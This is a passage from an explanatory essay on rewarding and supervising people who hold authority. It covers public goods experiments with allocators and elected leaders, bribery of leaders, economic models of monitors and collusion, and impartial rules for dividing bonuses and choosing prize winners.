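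A selfish allocator who can keep the whole pool should contribute everything, since she gets back 1.6 points for each point she puts in. Karakostas and colleagues therefore forced the allocator to contribute everything. They forced one member of each equal-share team to do the same, to keep the comparison fair.

| Average per round | Equal shares | With an allocator |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each ordinary member | 9.9 | 15.0 |
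| Earnings of each ordinary member | 30.0 | 26.5 |
| Earnings of the allocator, or of the forced contributor | 19.9 | 39.3 |
| Earnings of the whole team | 109.8 | 118.9 |

Teams with an allocator did about 8% better in total than equal-share teams, but the allocator took more than the whole gain. Ordinary members contributed about 50% more and earned less. Part of their loss comes from the design, because in the equal-share teams three people profit from a fourth who has to contribute everything. This doesn't affect the comparison of team totals.

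The allocator got these contributions by rewarding them. Each point that members contributed added 1.6 points to the pool, and she returned an average of 1.42 of those to them. Members who got back the full 1.6 nearly always contributed everything in the next round, while those who got nothing contributed little. Both returns and contributions fell in the later rounds.

Even a selfish allocator has a reason to pay members well while rounds remain. The kings played only once and had no such reason, which may explain some of the difference in how much they took.

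Two further experiments show that this works only for some kinds of task. In one, with 140 students, the team's lowest contribution determined the size of the pool, and having an allocator made no significant difference to contributions or earnings.

In the other experiment, with 92 students, only the highest contribution counted, so a team needed just one contributor. Nobody could compete to become the allocator, but ordinary members contributed 14.0 points when there was one and 6.9 when there wasn't, apparently competing for a larger share. The extra points produced nothing, and the team as a whole earned no more than it did without an allocator. The allocator averaged 56.6 points a round and the others 30.4.

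The allocator could reward contributors, punish free-riders and pay herself. Adding an allocator with all three powers raised production in the main game, but the experiment does not show how she would have rewarded and punished others if she could not pay herself.

### Elected allocators

Hamman, Weber and Woon (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, let players choose who held the role. Their first experiment had 216 people in 24 groups of nine. Each player received 100 tokens a round, and every member of a group received 0.15 tokens for each token contributed.

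All the groups began with five rounds of voluntary contributions, which fell from about 45% of the tokens to about 15%. Sixteen groups then elected an allocator at the start of every round. The allocator set each member's contribution separately, including her own, and everyone shared the pool equally. She couldn't take tokens from the pool, but she could exempt herself or her supporters from contributing.

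| Allocator's decision | Allocator gets | Others get |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes everything | 135 | 135 |
| Everyone except her contributes everything | 220 | 120 |
| She and four allies contribute nothing | 160 | 160 for each ally, 60 for each of the rest |

Average contributions stayed above 85% in the groups with elections. In four groups with neither elections nor discussion, they fell to about 1%. In another four groups, which could exchange messages but not elect anyone, contributions started high and dropped to 13%. Allocators chose full contributions from everyone in 73% of rounds. They exempted only themselves in 7%, and themselves and four allies in 3%.

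Voters knew each member's average contribution in the first five rounds, and ten of the sixteen groups began by electing their highest contributor. This mattered mostly because it kept out the lowest contributors. Allocators who had been their group's lowest contributor demanded full contributions from everyone in only 17% of their decisions, compared with 78% for the highest contributors and 85% for those in between. These figures give some support to Franklin's argument that the outcome depends on who gets the post, but nobody tested whether better people would seek the post if it were less profitable.

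Of these experiments, this one provides the most evidence about competition for the role. An allocator who exempted only herself earned 100 tokens more than anyone else, so a purely selfish player should always vote for herself. In the first election, 42% of players voted for themselves. Voting was free, so this figure shows how many people wanted the role but not how much they would have given up for it.

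Allocators who made everyone contribute won the next election 93% of the time. Those who exempted only themselves won 30% of the time, and those who exempted a majority won 60%. One allocator proposed exempting a majority in the group's chat, explaining, "I would always be leader because the vote is 5–4". Four others agreed, and the arrangement lasted several rounds. When one of the four later failed to vote for the allocator, the allocator tried to punish that player by making them contribute.

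The allocator in that group couldn't take tokens from the pool, but she exempted people in exchange for their votes. Barring the holder of a role from diverting resources to herself doesn't prevent this if she can move them to supporters who can keep her in office.

In a second experiment, with 108 people in 12 groups, players decided each round whether to put themselves under an elected allocator. Those who stayed out still shared in the pool. Groups contributed 11% of their tokens without discussion and 60% with it, and the most successful groups agreed that the allocator should contribute nothing if anyone stayed out. In one group, the player who had contributed least at the start refused to contribute until the others agreed to elect them allocator. Fleiß and Palan's volunteers accepted authority without discussion, but in their game anyone who stayed out of the group lost its benefits.

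Hamman and colleagues changed both who decided and how the group chose that person, so their results can't separate the effect of elections from that of central control. Other evidence suggests that central control accounts for much of the effect on contributions. The randomly chosen holders in Graz also achieved contributions of around 90%. Fleiß and Palan describe an experiment by Bolle and Vogel, in groups of three, that found no significant difference between elected and randomly chosen allocators. Elections may do more to limit selfishness than to raise contributions. Holders exempted only themselves in 7% of rounds under Hamman and colleagues' rules, whereas holders in Graz contributed nothing while others gave everything in 26% of rounds, although the two games differ in other ways too.

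### Allocators who get none of the pool

Cox and Stoddard (2023), in *Inequality and the Allocation of Collective Goods*, used a third-party allocator, who divided a group's product but received no part of it. Their 428 participants, at two American universities, formed 95 groups that played for ten rounds. In 47 groups, four contributors shared the pool equally. Each of the other 48 had four contributors and an allocator, who saw each contribution and divided the pool among the contributors however she wished.

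The allocator still had a stake in the result, because the experimenter paid her a quarter of the pool's value from money outside the pool. She would have received that share as one of four equal members, so her position resembles that of a holder with an ordinary member's share and no private benefit. She had no tokens to hold back and could earn more only by getting the others to contribute.

In the simplest groups, each contributor had 10 tokens and the experimenter multiplied contributions by 2.4. Having an allocator raised the contributors' earnings by about 16% of the maximum possible, or roughly 15 tokens a round for the group. Contributions usually fall over the course of such games, but in these groups they rose slightly.

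This allocator and the one in Munich both raised contributions, but ordinary members earned more under Cox and Stoddard's allocator and less under the one who could pay herself. Cox and Stoddard also mention an experiment by Drouvelis and colleagues in which team leaders who could pay themselves raised production and kept most of the gain. The ban on taking is the obvious explanation for the difference, but no single experiment compared allocators with and without the ban, and the games had different multipliers.

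The contributors in Cox and Stoddard's experiment also didn't have to pay their allocator. The experimenter paid her up to 24 tokens a round, which is a quarter of the value of a full pool (96 tokens) and more than the 15 she added. If the group had paid her at that rate from the pool, the contributors would have been worse off than with equal shares. A smaller percentage might have motivated her just as well, but the experiment didn't test one.

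Allocators achieved less in unequal groups. When two contributors had 15 tokens and two had 5, the improvement was about 8% of the maximum. When all four had 10 tokens but two were three times as productive as the others, it was about 5%.

Cox and Stoddard attribute this to disagreement about fairness. In the groups with unequal tokens, each rich member produced 35% of the pool on average and each poor member 15%, yet allocators gave each of them about 25%. This rewards the poor members for contributing a larger part of what they had, but leaves the rich with less reason to contribute. An allocator who cannot favour herself still has to judge which of these claims is fairer.

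The computer assigned the role, as in most of these experiments, so the results only concern how people perform in it. Cox and Stoddard also distinguish their allocator from the "impartial spectator" of other experiments, who receives a flat fee. Their results therefore don't show whether someone paid that way would take as much care over the division.

### Leaders who take bribes

An allocator who can't pay herself from the pool may still accept money from the people she judges. Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues (2017), in *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire*, tested this with a public goods game, since adapted for language-model agents, in which a leader can punish the other players. In the bribery version, players can also pay the leader, who can take the money instead of punishing a free-rider.

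The possibility of bribery reduced contributions to the public good by 25%. The leader could punish whether or not bribery was possible, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of private benefit than the experiments that introduce an allocator.

Giving leaders more power also reduced contributions, whereas in ordinary punishment games it usually raises them. Bribery can cancel the benefit of a stronger leader, as a numerical example shows. Suppose one of the five players in the earlier game is the leader, and each player again has 20 tokens, with a multiplier of 1.6. Contributing 20 tokens returns 6.4 to each player, so the contributor loses 13.6. If the leader can impose a fine of 18, a player loses less by contributing than by being fined.

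If the players can offer bribes, a free-rider would pay up to 13.6 to escape the fine. Letting him off costs the leader only her own share of the missing contribution, which is 6.4. At a bribe of 10, the free-rider and the leader each gain 3.6, and the other three players lose 6.4 each.

If the leader could fine him only 5, he would offer her no more than 5. She would gain by accepting, since so small a fine wouldn't make him contribute. The other players would lose nothing from the bribe. In this example, a stronger leader can collect a larger bribe but doesn't raise contributions. Contributions may fall if players who would have given voluntarily stop when they see others paying bribes instead.

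With a lower multiplier, the leader's ordinary share of the common product protects the other members less. If the multiplier falls to 1.2, contributing costs a member 15.2, and the leader loses only 4.8 by letting a free-rider off. Any bribe between 4.8 and 15.2 then benefits both of them, compared with a range of 6.4 to 13.6 before.

*Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes corruption as a conflict between cooperation at different scales. In the example, the leader and the free-rider cooperate at the expense of the group. On this view, a leader may take bribes out of greater loyalty to a smaller circle rather than unusual selfishness. The 2017 experiment also found that people who had grown up in more corrupt societies accepted more bribes, so the same rules can produce different results depending on who holds the role.

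Muthukrishna and colleagues then tried several measures against corruption, including transparency. These helped in some conditions but could reduce contributions even further when leaders were weak and the public good brought poor returns. One plausible reason is that players learn from disclosure how common bribery is, as well as who is doing it. If the leader can't punish effectively and contributing earns little, a player who learns that others are paying bribes has good reason to stop contributing.

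## Paying the monitor: what economic theory says about a supervisor with no stake

In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that someone who monitors a team will do it properly only if they are the residual claimant, the person who keeps the profit. This is nearly the opposite of Franklin's view that an executive would govern better without a salary.

### Why the monitor should keep the profit

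Their argument concerns work in which nobody can tell from the result who did what. Suppose two people work together and split the output equally. Each person who works adds 10 to the output but puts in effort equivalent to a loss of 6. If both work, each ends with 10 − 6 = 4. But a worker who shirks saves 6 in effort and loses only 5, which is half of the missing 10. Both therefore shirk and end with nothing.

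A monitor can prevent shirking by watching the workers and paying only those who work. Say two workers together produce 20, she pays each of them 7, and watching costs her 2. If she is the residual claimant, she keeps 20 − 14 − 2 = 4, and if she stops watching, the workers shirk and she has nothing to keep. If she were paid a fixed fee instead, she would save 2 by not watching and lose nothing.

Keeping the profit also makes the monitor hard to bribe. A worker who wants to shirk and still be paid 7 would offer her up to 6, the value of the effort he saves, but his shirking costs her 10. If she worked for an absent owner and received only a share of the output, she would lose only that share of the 10, and the worker could afford to bribe her unless her share was at least 60%.

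Alchian and Demsetz gave the monitor other rights besides the profit. 鵜野 (2024), in *階層組織の失敗*, a Japanese review of the later debate, quotes the full list, which includes changing the team's membership and selling the whole position. The power to dismiss people may matter as much as the money. Essential Scholars (2023), an introduction to these economists' ideas, describes student research groups whose leaders had little incentive to stop shirking. The leaders had no profit to protect, but they also couldn't dismiss anyone and had to keep studying with the people they would have confronted.

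### What a group pays for a leader

A residual claimant can also profit by paying the workers less. The allocators in Munich who could pay themselves took more than the gain they produced. Competition for the role can limit this, as Hooper and colleagues showed in an evolutionary model of groups that choose whether to have a leader.

In the model, each of n members contributes to a public good at a cost of c and produces a benefit of b. The leader takes a fraction t of what they produce and spends m on monitoring each of them. If everyone contributes and pays this tax, the earnings per round are

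- each member: (1 − t) × b − c
- the leader: n × (t × b − m)

In a group of 20 members with b = 2, c = 1 and m = 0.05, the leader needs a tax above 2.5% to cover her costs. As long as the tax is below 50%, members are better off than in a group where nobody contributes. Just under that limit, the leader earns almost 19 a round and the members almost nothing.

If groups choose the candidate who offers the lowest tax, rivals undercut one another until the leader earns no more than a member. In this example that happens at a tax of about 4.8%, when each earns about 0.9. Having one leader also makes monitoring cheaper, since it costs her 1 a round in total, while 20 members who all monitored one another would spend 19.

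At that tax, the leader's income comes from the group's output, but she earns no rent from her office, since she would do equally well as a member. Paying a leader therefore doesn't have to make the role worth competing for. Hooper and colleagues list several conditions under which leaders would still keep a rent, such as when a leader can monitor more cheaply than her rivals or when members find it costly to replace her.

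Leaders also appear where the model predicts them. In Lamalera, Indonesia, a manager coordinates each crew of eight to twelve men that hunts sperm whales, but people in the same community fish with lines and nets without one. Every leader in the model monitors faithfully, so the model explains why groups would pay for supervision, but not whether the payment makes a leader supervise.

### An outsider who profits when the team fails

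Bengt Holmström looked for a way to manage without a monitor. His *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) proves that a team can't make everyone work efficiently if it shares out all its output and can observe only the total.

In the example with two workers, each must lose at least 6 in pay when output falls from 20 to 10, or shirking would be worthwhile. Since output doesn't reveal who shirked, both must lose at least 6, or at least 12 in total. But a team that shares out everything it produces can cut total pay only by 10, the amount output fell.

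With these all-or-nothing workers, sharing would succeed if effort cost 5 or less. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) proves that no way of sharing the whole output can sustain efficient effort when workers can vary their effort by small amounts. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort adds exactly what it costs. To deter every worker from slacking slightly, a team of n must therefore cut total pay by about n times the output it loses, but when workers share the whole output, total pay falls only by the lost output itself.

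Holmström's remedy is to make total pay fall by more than output when someone shirks. Each worker receives 10 if output reaches 20, and nothing otherwise. Shirking still saves a worker 6 but now loses the worker 10 in pay. The workers can't enforce this rule alone, because after missing the target they would rather split the remaining 10 than throw it away. They promise it instead to an outsider, who neither works nor watches anyone. The rule makes full effort possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a worker who expects the other to shirk will shirk too.

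The outsider earns nothing if the team succeeds and 10 if one worker shirks. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, pointed out that this gives him a reason to sabotage the team. He can bribe one worker to shirk. That worker gives up a net gain of 4, so any bribe between 4 and 10 benefits them both. With a bribe of 7, each is better off by 3.

| | Both work | The outsider bribes one worker to shirk |
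|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0 | 3 |
| Bribed worker | 4 | 7 |
| Other worker | 4 | −6 |
| Total | 8 | 4 |

A worker who suspects such a deal will not work either, and the scheme collapses.

The temptation is greater if a worker can fall just short of the target. Suppose output is 19. The outsider collects all of it, pays the worker who fell short slightly more than her lost bonus of 10, and keeps almost 9. Eswaran and Kotwal give this danger as a reason firms pay for active supervision, even though collective penalties would be cheaper.

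### Trying to keep the outsider honest

*The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking* (Gaynor 1989) replied that a team can remove the outsider's motive to cheat. As 鵜野 explains, Gaynor proposed letting the workers dismiss the outsider after a missed target, having rivals compete to do the job for less, or paying the outsider a fixed fee. In the example, the team could pay each worker 9 for reaching the target and the outsider 2 whatever happened. The outsider would then gain nothing by sabotaging the team.

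Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller answered in 1992 that these measures create new problems. Workers who can dismiss the outsider can also make him return the money, which removes the penalty for shirking. A missed target doesn't prove that he bribed anyone, since a machine may have broken down. If the money goes to a charity instead, the charity has a reason to bribe a worker. An outsider on a fixed fee has no reason to find out whether the team met its target.

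It can be difficult for workers to check the profit figure that determines their bonus. In 1988 the chemical company Du Pont offered its fibres staff a bonus tied to the division's profits. A union representative asked how the workers would know whether they had reached the target, because managers could adjust the reported profit.

Some teams could do without an outsider. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, sharing the whole output can usually work if the team can measure enough separate parts of it. Two parts are enough for three or more workers who each choose only how hard to work. In *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, Rasmusen (1987) proposed a "massacre" contract for workers who dislike risk, which punishes all but one of them after a poor result. If the two workers produced only 10, one of them, chosen at random, would have to pay 50, and the other would receive 60. Each would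 still receive 5 on average, but the fear of losing 50 might make both work.

### How large a bribe a salary can stop

Holmström's outsider on a fixed fee is paid the same whatever he decides. He has no reason to harm the team, but no financial reason to refuse a bribe either. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, studied how to pay someone in that position.

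Suppose a post pays w more than its holder could earn elsewhere. Someone offers her a bribe of B. If she takes it, there is a probability q that her employer finds out and dismisses her, though she keeps the bribe. Taking it is therefore worth

B − q × w,

and she refuses any bribe smaller than q × w. With a premium of 50 and a 10% chance of discovery, she refuses bribes below 5. With no premium the threshold is zero, so any bribe tempts a holder who cares only about money and has nothing else to lose.

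The premium is also a prize for whoever wins the post. In the contest model, five equal rivals together spend four-fifths of the prize, or 40 for a premium of 50. Stopping bribes below B requires a premium of B/q, so the rivals spend 0.8 × B/q. The next table applies this to bribes below 5.

| Chance of discovering a bribe | Premium needed | Spending by five rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 80 |
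| 10% | 50 | 40 |
| 25% | 20 | 16 |
| 50% | 10 | 8 |

These figures quantify the disagreement between Bentham and Franklin. If the chance of discovery is 10%, ensuring that the holder refuses a bribe larger by 1 adds 8 to the total that five rivals spend competing for the post. Doubling the chance of discovery halves that increase.

People also compete for an unpaid post if they expect its holder to take bribes. Suppose the holder will be offered one bribe of 5. An unpaid holder accepts it, so the post is worth 5 and the five rivals spend a total of 4 trying to win it. A premium slightly above 50 stops the bribe but raises their total spending to slightly above 40. The premium itself only moves money from the group to the holder, but the extra 36 or so that the rivals spend is wasted. Paying for honesty therefore makes sense only if the corrupt decision would cost the group more than that.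 Real rivals would probably waste more, since people in contest experiments usually overspend.

### Making dismissal costly without creating a prize

A fine deters bribes without making the post more attractive. If the holder loses her premium w and pays a fine F when her employer catches her, she refuses bribes below q × (w + F), where q is the chance of discovery. With a 10% chance of discovery, a fine of 50 raises that threshold by 5, as does a premium of 50. With a 0.1% chance, a fine of 5,000 would raise it by the same amount.

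*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* notes that some economic models imply penalties so extreme that they amount to burning offenders in oil. Governments can't go that far, because fairness and constitutional limits require a punishment to fit the crime. Many role holders also couldn't pay a large fine, and mistaken convictions do more harm as penalties grow.

Becker and Stigler suggested charging an entrance fee. If the holder pays 50 to take up a post with a premium of 50, the fee cancels the premium and rivals have no financial reason to fight for the post. But once she has paid, she has 50 to lose. The money also goes to the group instead of being wasted on a contest. Alchian and Demsetz's monitor can similarly sell her position, at a price that reflects the profits the buyer expects.

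The trade-off between keeping the holder honest and avoiding a contest for the post is therefore sharpest where a group can neither impose a large fine nor sell the post. Selling the post limits it to candidates with 50 to spare, which favours the rich, as Aristotle expected unpaid office to do. It also gives the group a reason to dismiss an honest holder so that it can sell the post again. Genoa avoided much of the contest for its well-paid post by hiring only outsiders.

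### Who catches the monitor

A salary or fine deters bribes only if someone might discover them, and the holder can bribe that person too. Jean Tirole modelled this kind of collusion in 1986 with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor may find evidence that the worker wants to hide, and the worker can pay the supervisor to conceal it. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor more for the evidence than the worker would pay to suppress it.

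If a worker would pay a supervisor up to 6 to hide his wrongdoing, a reward of 7 for reporting it is enough to make her refuse, even if nobody could ever detect the bribe. Becker and Stigler similarly proposed giving enforcers a share of the compensation they recover for victims. Such rewards give the supervisor a private benefit from finding wrongdoing. If she can invent evidence, she can also earn money by accusing honest workers, or by threatening to.

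Collusion is harder to prevent when workers have little money to lose. In *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998), workers share information that their employer lacks, and they can't pay large penalties. The division of gains among them then affects how well the arrangement works, and the employer can influence that division by choosing how to delegate.

Adding layers of inspectors can make honesty very expensive. A holder who would lose a premium of 50 will pay an inspector up to 50 to say nothing. If the inspector's own superior would discover that bribe 10% of the time, the inspector needs a premium of 500 to refuse it. At the same detection rate, whoever checks the inspector needs a premium of 5,000.

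*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models guardians who have no ethical motives and monitor one another in a chain, where neighbours can make corrupt deals to avoid punishment. It finds that monitoring is impossible under these conditions unless rewards or punishments can be unlimited.

### Testing the monitor

A monitor may also fail because watching is tedious. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) proposed a contract that makes the monitor responsible for the monitoring itself rather than for the whole firm's profits. The central idea is to test her with cases whose answers the employer already knows. The contract can work even when watching takes effort and nobody else sees what she sees.

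Suppose watching costs the monitor 1 a day. On one day in ten, chosen at random, the employer secretly tells the worker to shirk. The monitor earns 12 if she reports it, and pays a fine of 2 for reporting shirking on any other day. Her average daily earnings depend on what she does:

- if she watches and reports honestly: 0.1 × 12 − 1 = 0.2
- if she never watches and never reports anyone: 0
- if she never watches and reports shirking every day: 0.1 × 12 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.6

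The monitor does best by watching, and the job leaves her only 0.2 a day better off, so people have little reason to compete for it. The employer loses some output to the tests. The employer can test less often by offering a larger reward, but with one test every hundred days the reward would have to exceed 100.

In this example, the worker can defeat the scheme by telling the monitor which days are tests. She can then collect the rewards without watching him, and he can shirk on other days without fear of being reported. Tests therefore work better against a lazy monitor than against one who colludes with the worker, unless the employer can set them without the worker's help.

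### Holders who care about the task

All these schemes are for holders who respond only to money, and Strulovici's pessimistic result depends on that assumption. If taking a bribe troubles a holder as much as losing s would, she refuses any bribe below s + q × w. With s at 5 and no premium, she is as honest as a purely selfish holder with a premium of 50 and a 10% chance of discovery. Unlike a premium, her scruples don't make the post more valuable, so they give nobody a reason to compete for it.

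Someone who values the post's power or prestige at 50 would lose that if dismissed, so she refuses the same bribes as someone paid a premium of 50. But she would also spend as much to win the post. A group that wants an honest holder and no contest for the post therefore needs someone with scruples about how she does the job.

Removing the salary doesn't reliably select honest people, because an unpaid post that attracts bribes is worth more to someone who would take them than to someone who would refuse. Past conduct can be a better guide. In the experiment by Hamman and colleagues, the people who contributed least were also the worst allocators.

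People sometimes look after a group's money for almost no personal gain. When Du Pont introduced its bonus, a marketing specialist told the *Wall Street Journal* that she would consider cutting her advertising budget by 10% to 20%. 鵜野 calculates that if she saved $10,000 and half of it went into a bonus pool for 20,000 employees, her share would be 25 cents, so the bonus alone gave her almost no reason to make the cut. She may have cared about the business or wanted to impress her managers, though a remark to a newspaper doesn't show what she later did.

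## Voting and division rules in which nobody can affect their own share

A group can sometimes avoid having to keep a supervisor honest by choosing rules under which nobody gains from making a dishonest decision. For example, when two children share a cake, one cuts it and the other chooses first. The cutter decides how to divide the cake but not who gets which piece. If she cuts it into two pieces she values equally, she is sure of getting half.

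In cut-and-choose, one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece first, but the cutter can still affect her own share. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is plain. The cutter likes both equally and knows that the other child wants only chocolate. She can put just over half the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. He takes the first piece, and she gets almost three-quarters of the cake.

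Under an impartial rule, no participant's report can change their own share or chance of selection. Such rules are most useful when colleagues who know one another's work better than any outsider does must divide a bonus or choose one of themselves for a prize.

### Why average scores reward cheating

Three partners, Ann, Ben and Cara, have a £1,000 bonus to divide. Each scores the other two out of 10, and they split the money in proportion to the average score each receives. All three think Ann deserves 10, Ben 6 and Cara 4. If they report honestly, they get £500, £300 and £200.

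If Cara gives each of the others a 1, Ann's average falls to 5.5 and Ben's to 3.5, while Cara's stays at 4. Her share rises to 4/13 of the bonus, or £308. If all three do this, they split the money equally, no matter who did the work.

*Manipulation and peer mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2024) reviews evidence that people do cheat in this way. Employees gave lower grades to colleagues competing with them for the same promotion and tended to inflate the grades of those who weren't. In a laboratory experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, participants prepared letters for posting and then judged one another's work. When a bonus depended on these judgments, they undercounted their rivals' letters and, more often, marked down the quality, which is harder to check.

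A simple remedy is to give each partner a third of the bonus to divide between the other two. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2016) describes a rule of this kind. Nobody can affect their own share, and the partners receive the whole bonus. But no partner can get more than two-thirds, and the result can differ from the division that everyone thinks is right. When all three think they should get £500, £300 and £200 and report honestly, they get £446, £325 and £229.

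### Dividing a bonus impartially

De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), in *Impartial division of a dollar*, looked for impartial rules that also respect agreement: if some division fits everyone's report, the partners get that division. Each partner reports only how much the others deserve relative to one another. With three partners, Ann's share of the bonus is

1 / (1 + b + c),

where b is what Ben deserves as a multiple of what Ann deserves, according to Cara, and c is what Cara deserves as a multiple of what Ann deserves, according to Ben. With honest reports, b is 0.6 and c is 0.4, so Ann gets half. The same calculation gives Ben 30% and Cara 20%.

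The table shows what happens when Cara gives both of the others a 1, which implies that they deserve equal amounts.

| | Everyone honest, either rule | Cara cheats, average scores | Cara cheats, impartial rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | £500 | £423 | £417 |
| Ben | £300 | £269 | £375 |
| Cara | £200 | £308 | £200 |
| Unpaid | £0 | £0 | £8 |

Cara gains nothing under the impartial rule, but £8 goes to nobody. The more the reports conflict, the more money is left over. If Cara claimed that Ben deserved ten times as much as Ann, £146 would be left over.

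With three partners, this waste is unavoidable. Ben's and Cara's reports together imply a complete division, and Ann could always send a report that agrees with it. She would then have to receive the share it gives her, and because her report can't affect her share, she must receive that amount whatever she reports. The same argument fixes Ben's and Cara's shares, so de Clippel and colleagues conclude that only this rule is both impartial and faithful to agreement.

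The partners can't divide the leftover money among themselves without giving someone a reason to lie. If an outsider keeps it, he profits from their disagreements, much as Holmström's outsider profited when a team missed its target. But partners who talk before they report have a shared reason to settle their differences.

With four or more partners, an impartial rule can respect agreement and still pay out everything. The method has four steps:

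1. Divide the bonus into as many equal parts as there are partners, and assign each part to a different partner.
2. For each part, ignore the report of the partner it is assigned to.
3. Use the other reports to pay everyone else from that part, with a formula like the one for three partners. Where two reports compare the same pair of people, average them.
4. Give whatever is left of the part to the partner it is assigned to.

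That partner is the residual claimant for one part of the bonus, but she has no say in how much of it remains.

Suppose Dan joins the firm and everyone thinks he deserves a 5. The agreed division is now £400 for Ann, £240 for Ben, £160 for Cara and £200 for Dan. If Cara gives all the others a 1, Ann gets £347, Ben £260 and Dan £233. Cara still gets £160, and the total is still £1,000. With average scores, the same lie would raise her share to £211.

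Olckers and Walsh note that the website Spliddit offers this method for dividing credit for a joint project, but they found no study that focused on how well it works there.

### Choosing one winner

A group can't split a prize such as an award or a post. If the person with the most nominations wins, voters again have a reason to lie, because someone who is tied with a rival she has nominated can win by switching her nomination to somebody else.

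*Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (Holzman and Moulin, 2013) studies groups in which everyone nominates one other person. In one of its methods, the organiser divides the group into districts, such as fields of research. Anyone nominated by more than half of their own district becomes a local winner. Everyone else's original nominations then decide which local winner gets the prize.

Nobody can nominate herself, so a member's ballot can't affect whether she is a local winner. If she becomes a candidate, her ballot no longer counts. There may be no local winner, so the organiser names a default winner in advance and ignores that person's ballot when looking for local winners. The default winner may get the prize without any nominations.

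This flaw is hard to avoid. Holzman and Moulin proved that no impartial rule can guarantee both of the following:

- someone whom everybody else nominates always wins
- the winner always has at least one nomination

The proof is difficult, but a related result is easy to see. If people may abstain, the only person nominated can lose to someone with no nominations. Suppose everyone abstains and the rule makes Ann the winner. If Ann instead nominates Ben, she must still win, because her ballot can't affect her chances. Ben then loses despite having the only nomination.

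They also proved that an impartial rule without a lottery can't use a single anonymous ballot box, unless the same person wins however people vote. The organiser must know who cast each ballot to stop it from helping that person.

A lottery avoids the second result. The organiser can draw one ballot from the box and give the prize to the person named on it. In a group of ten, someone nominated by all nine others wins 90% of the time and loses only if her own ballot is drawn. The organiser can also withhold the prize unless someone gets more than half of the nominations. This is impartial and allows secret ballots, but often there will be no winner.

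### What a lottery can guarantee

Other researchers have asked how close an impartial rule can come to choosing the most popular person. Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, begin with a method that Alon and colleagues proposed. Members may nominate any number of others, and the organiser tosses a coin for each member to make them either a judge or a candidate. The candidate with the most nominations from judges wins.

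The most popular member is a candidate half the time. When she is, about half of her nominations come from judges. The winner therefore has, on average, at least a quarter of the nominations that the most popular member has. The worst case is a group with only one nomination, which counts only if the nominee is a candidate and the nominator is a judge. If the most popular member has ten nominations, the guarantee rises to about 44%.

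The judges in this method have authority but cannot win the prize, so nobody who wants to win would compete to be a judge. The prize is still worth competing for, and an impartial rule only stops people from using their own ballots to improve their chances of winning it.

The two-group method ignores many nominations. Fischer and Klimm improved on it by considering members one at a time in random order:

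1. The first person in the order becomes the provisional leader.
2. The organiser compares the next person with the leader, counting only nominations from people earlier in the order and ignoring the leader's own.
3. If the newcomer has at least as many nominations as the leader, she takes the lead. The old leader is out, and his nominations now count.
4. After the last comparison, the leader wins.

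The method is impartial because nobody's nominations count until that person can no longer win, but it can still pick the wrong person. Suppose Ben, Cara and Dan nominate Ann, and Ann nominates Ben. Ann wins if the order is Dan, Ben, Ann, Cara. If the order is Ann, Ben, Cara, Dan, then she leads before any nominations count and loses a zero-to-zero tie to Ben, who goes on to win the prize even though he has one nomination and she has three.

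Averaged over all possible orders, the winner has at least half as many nominations as the most popular member. Bousquet, Norin and Vetta (2014) give a short proof in *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection*. Suppose Ann is the most popular member, with three nominations. If two of her nominators come before her, then after her turn the leader has at least two nominations, whether or not the leader is Ann. The leader's count never falls, so the final winner also has at least two. In a random order, the number of Ann's nominators who come before her is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, which averages 1.5, half her total. A single draw can do much worse than the average.

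No impartial rule can guarantee that the winner has, on average, more than half as many nominations as the most-nominated member. Suppose a group has two members, Ann and Ben, who nominate each other. At least one of them, say Ann, wins no more than half the time. If she withdraws her nomination of Ben, an impartial rule can't change her chance of winning. She now has the only nomination, but still wins no more than half the time.

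That is an extreme case, and larger votes allow much better results. Bousquet and colleagues showed that when the most popular member has enough nominations, the random-order method guarantees nearly three-quarters, and a new method they designed comes as close as one likes to choosing that member. In the new method, the organiser first picks a small random sample of members, who can't win, and uses their nominations to estimate how popular the others are. The organiser then considers the others from least to most popular, so that most nominations already count by the time the favourites are reached.

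Outside information can also improve these rules. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) studies rules for choosing several winners when the organiser has a prediction of who will get the most nominations. When there are many winners, one of the rules comes close to the best possible result if the prediction is right, and still guarantees about 63% of that result if it is wrong.

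### The cost in peer review

Guarantees describe the worst case, so they are little help in predicting how often an impartial rule would pick the wrong research proposals in practice. Aziz and colleagues estimated this with simulations based on a US National Science Foundation trial in which grant applicants reviewed one another's proposals.

One rule for awarding grants divides applicants into groups, and each applicant reviews proposals only from other groups. Every reviewer has one point to share among the proposals she reads. The more points a group's proposals receive, the more grants the group gets, and its highest-scoring members receive them. A lottery settles fractions of a grant. A reviewer always gives her whole point to other groups, so she can't change how many grants her own group gets or how she ranks within it.

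In simulations with 130 proposals, 30 grants and four groups, this method chose about one more proposal from outside the true top 30 than ordinary scoring did, and two more in the worst case. A simpler method that gave every group a fixed number of grants missed roughly one further good proposal, because the best proposals sometimes fell into the same group.

The simulated reviewers were honest under both systems. If real reviewers mark down their rivals, ordinary scoring would do worse than it did in the simulation, and the disadvantage of impartiality would be smaller. The simulation also assumed that all reviewers made equally large errors about the same true ranking. In practice, an applicant's closest rivals may be the people best able to judge her work, and some groupings would stop them from reviewing it.

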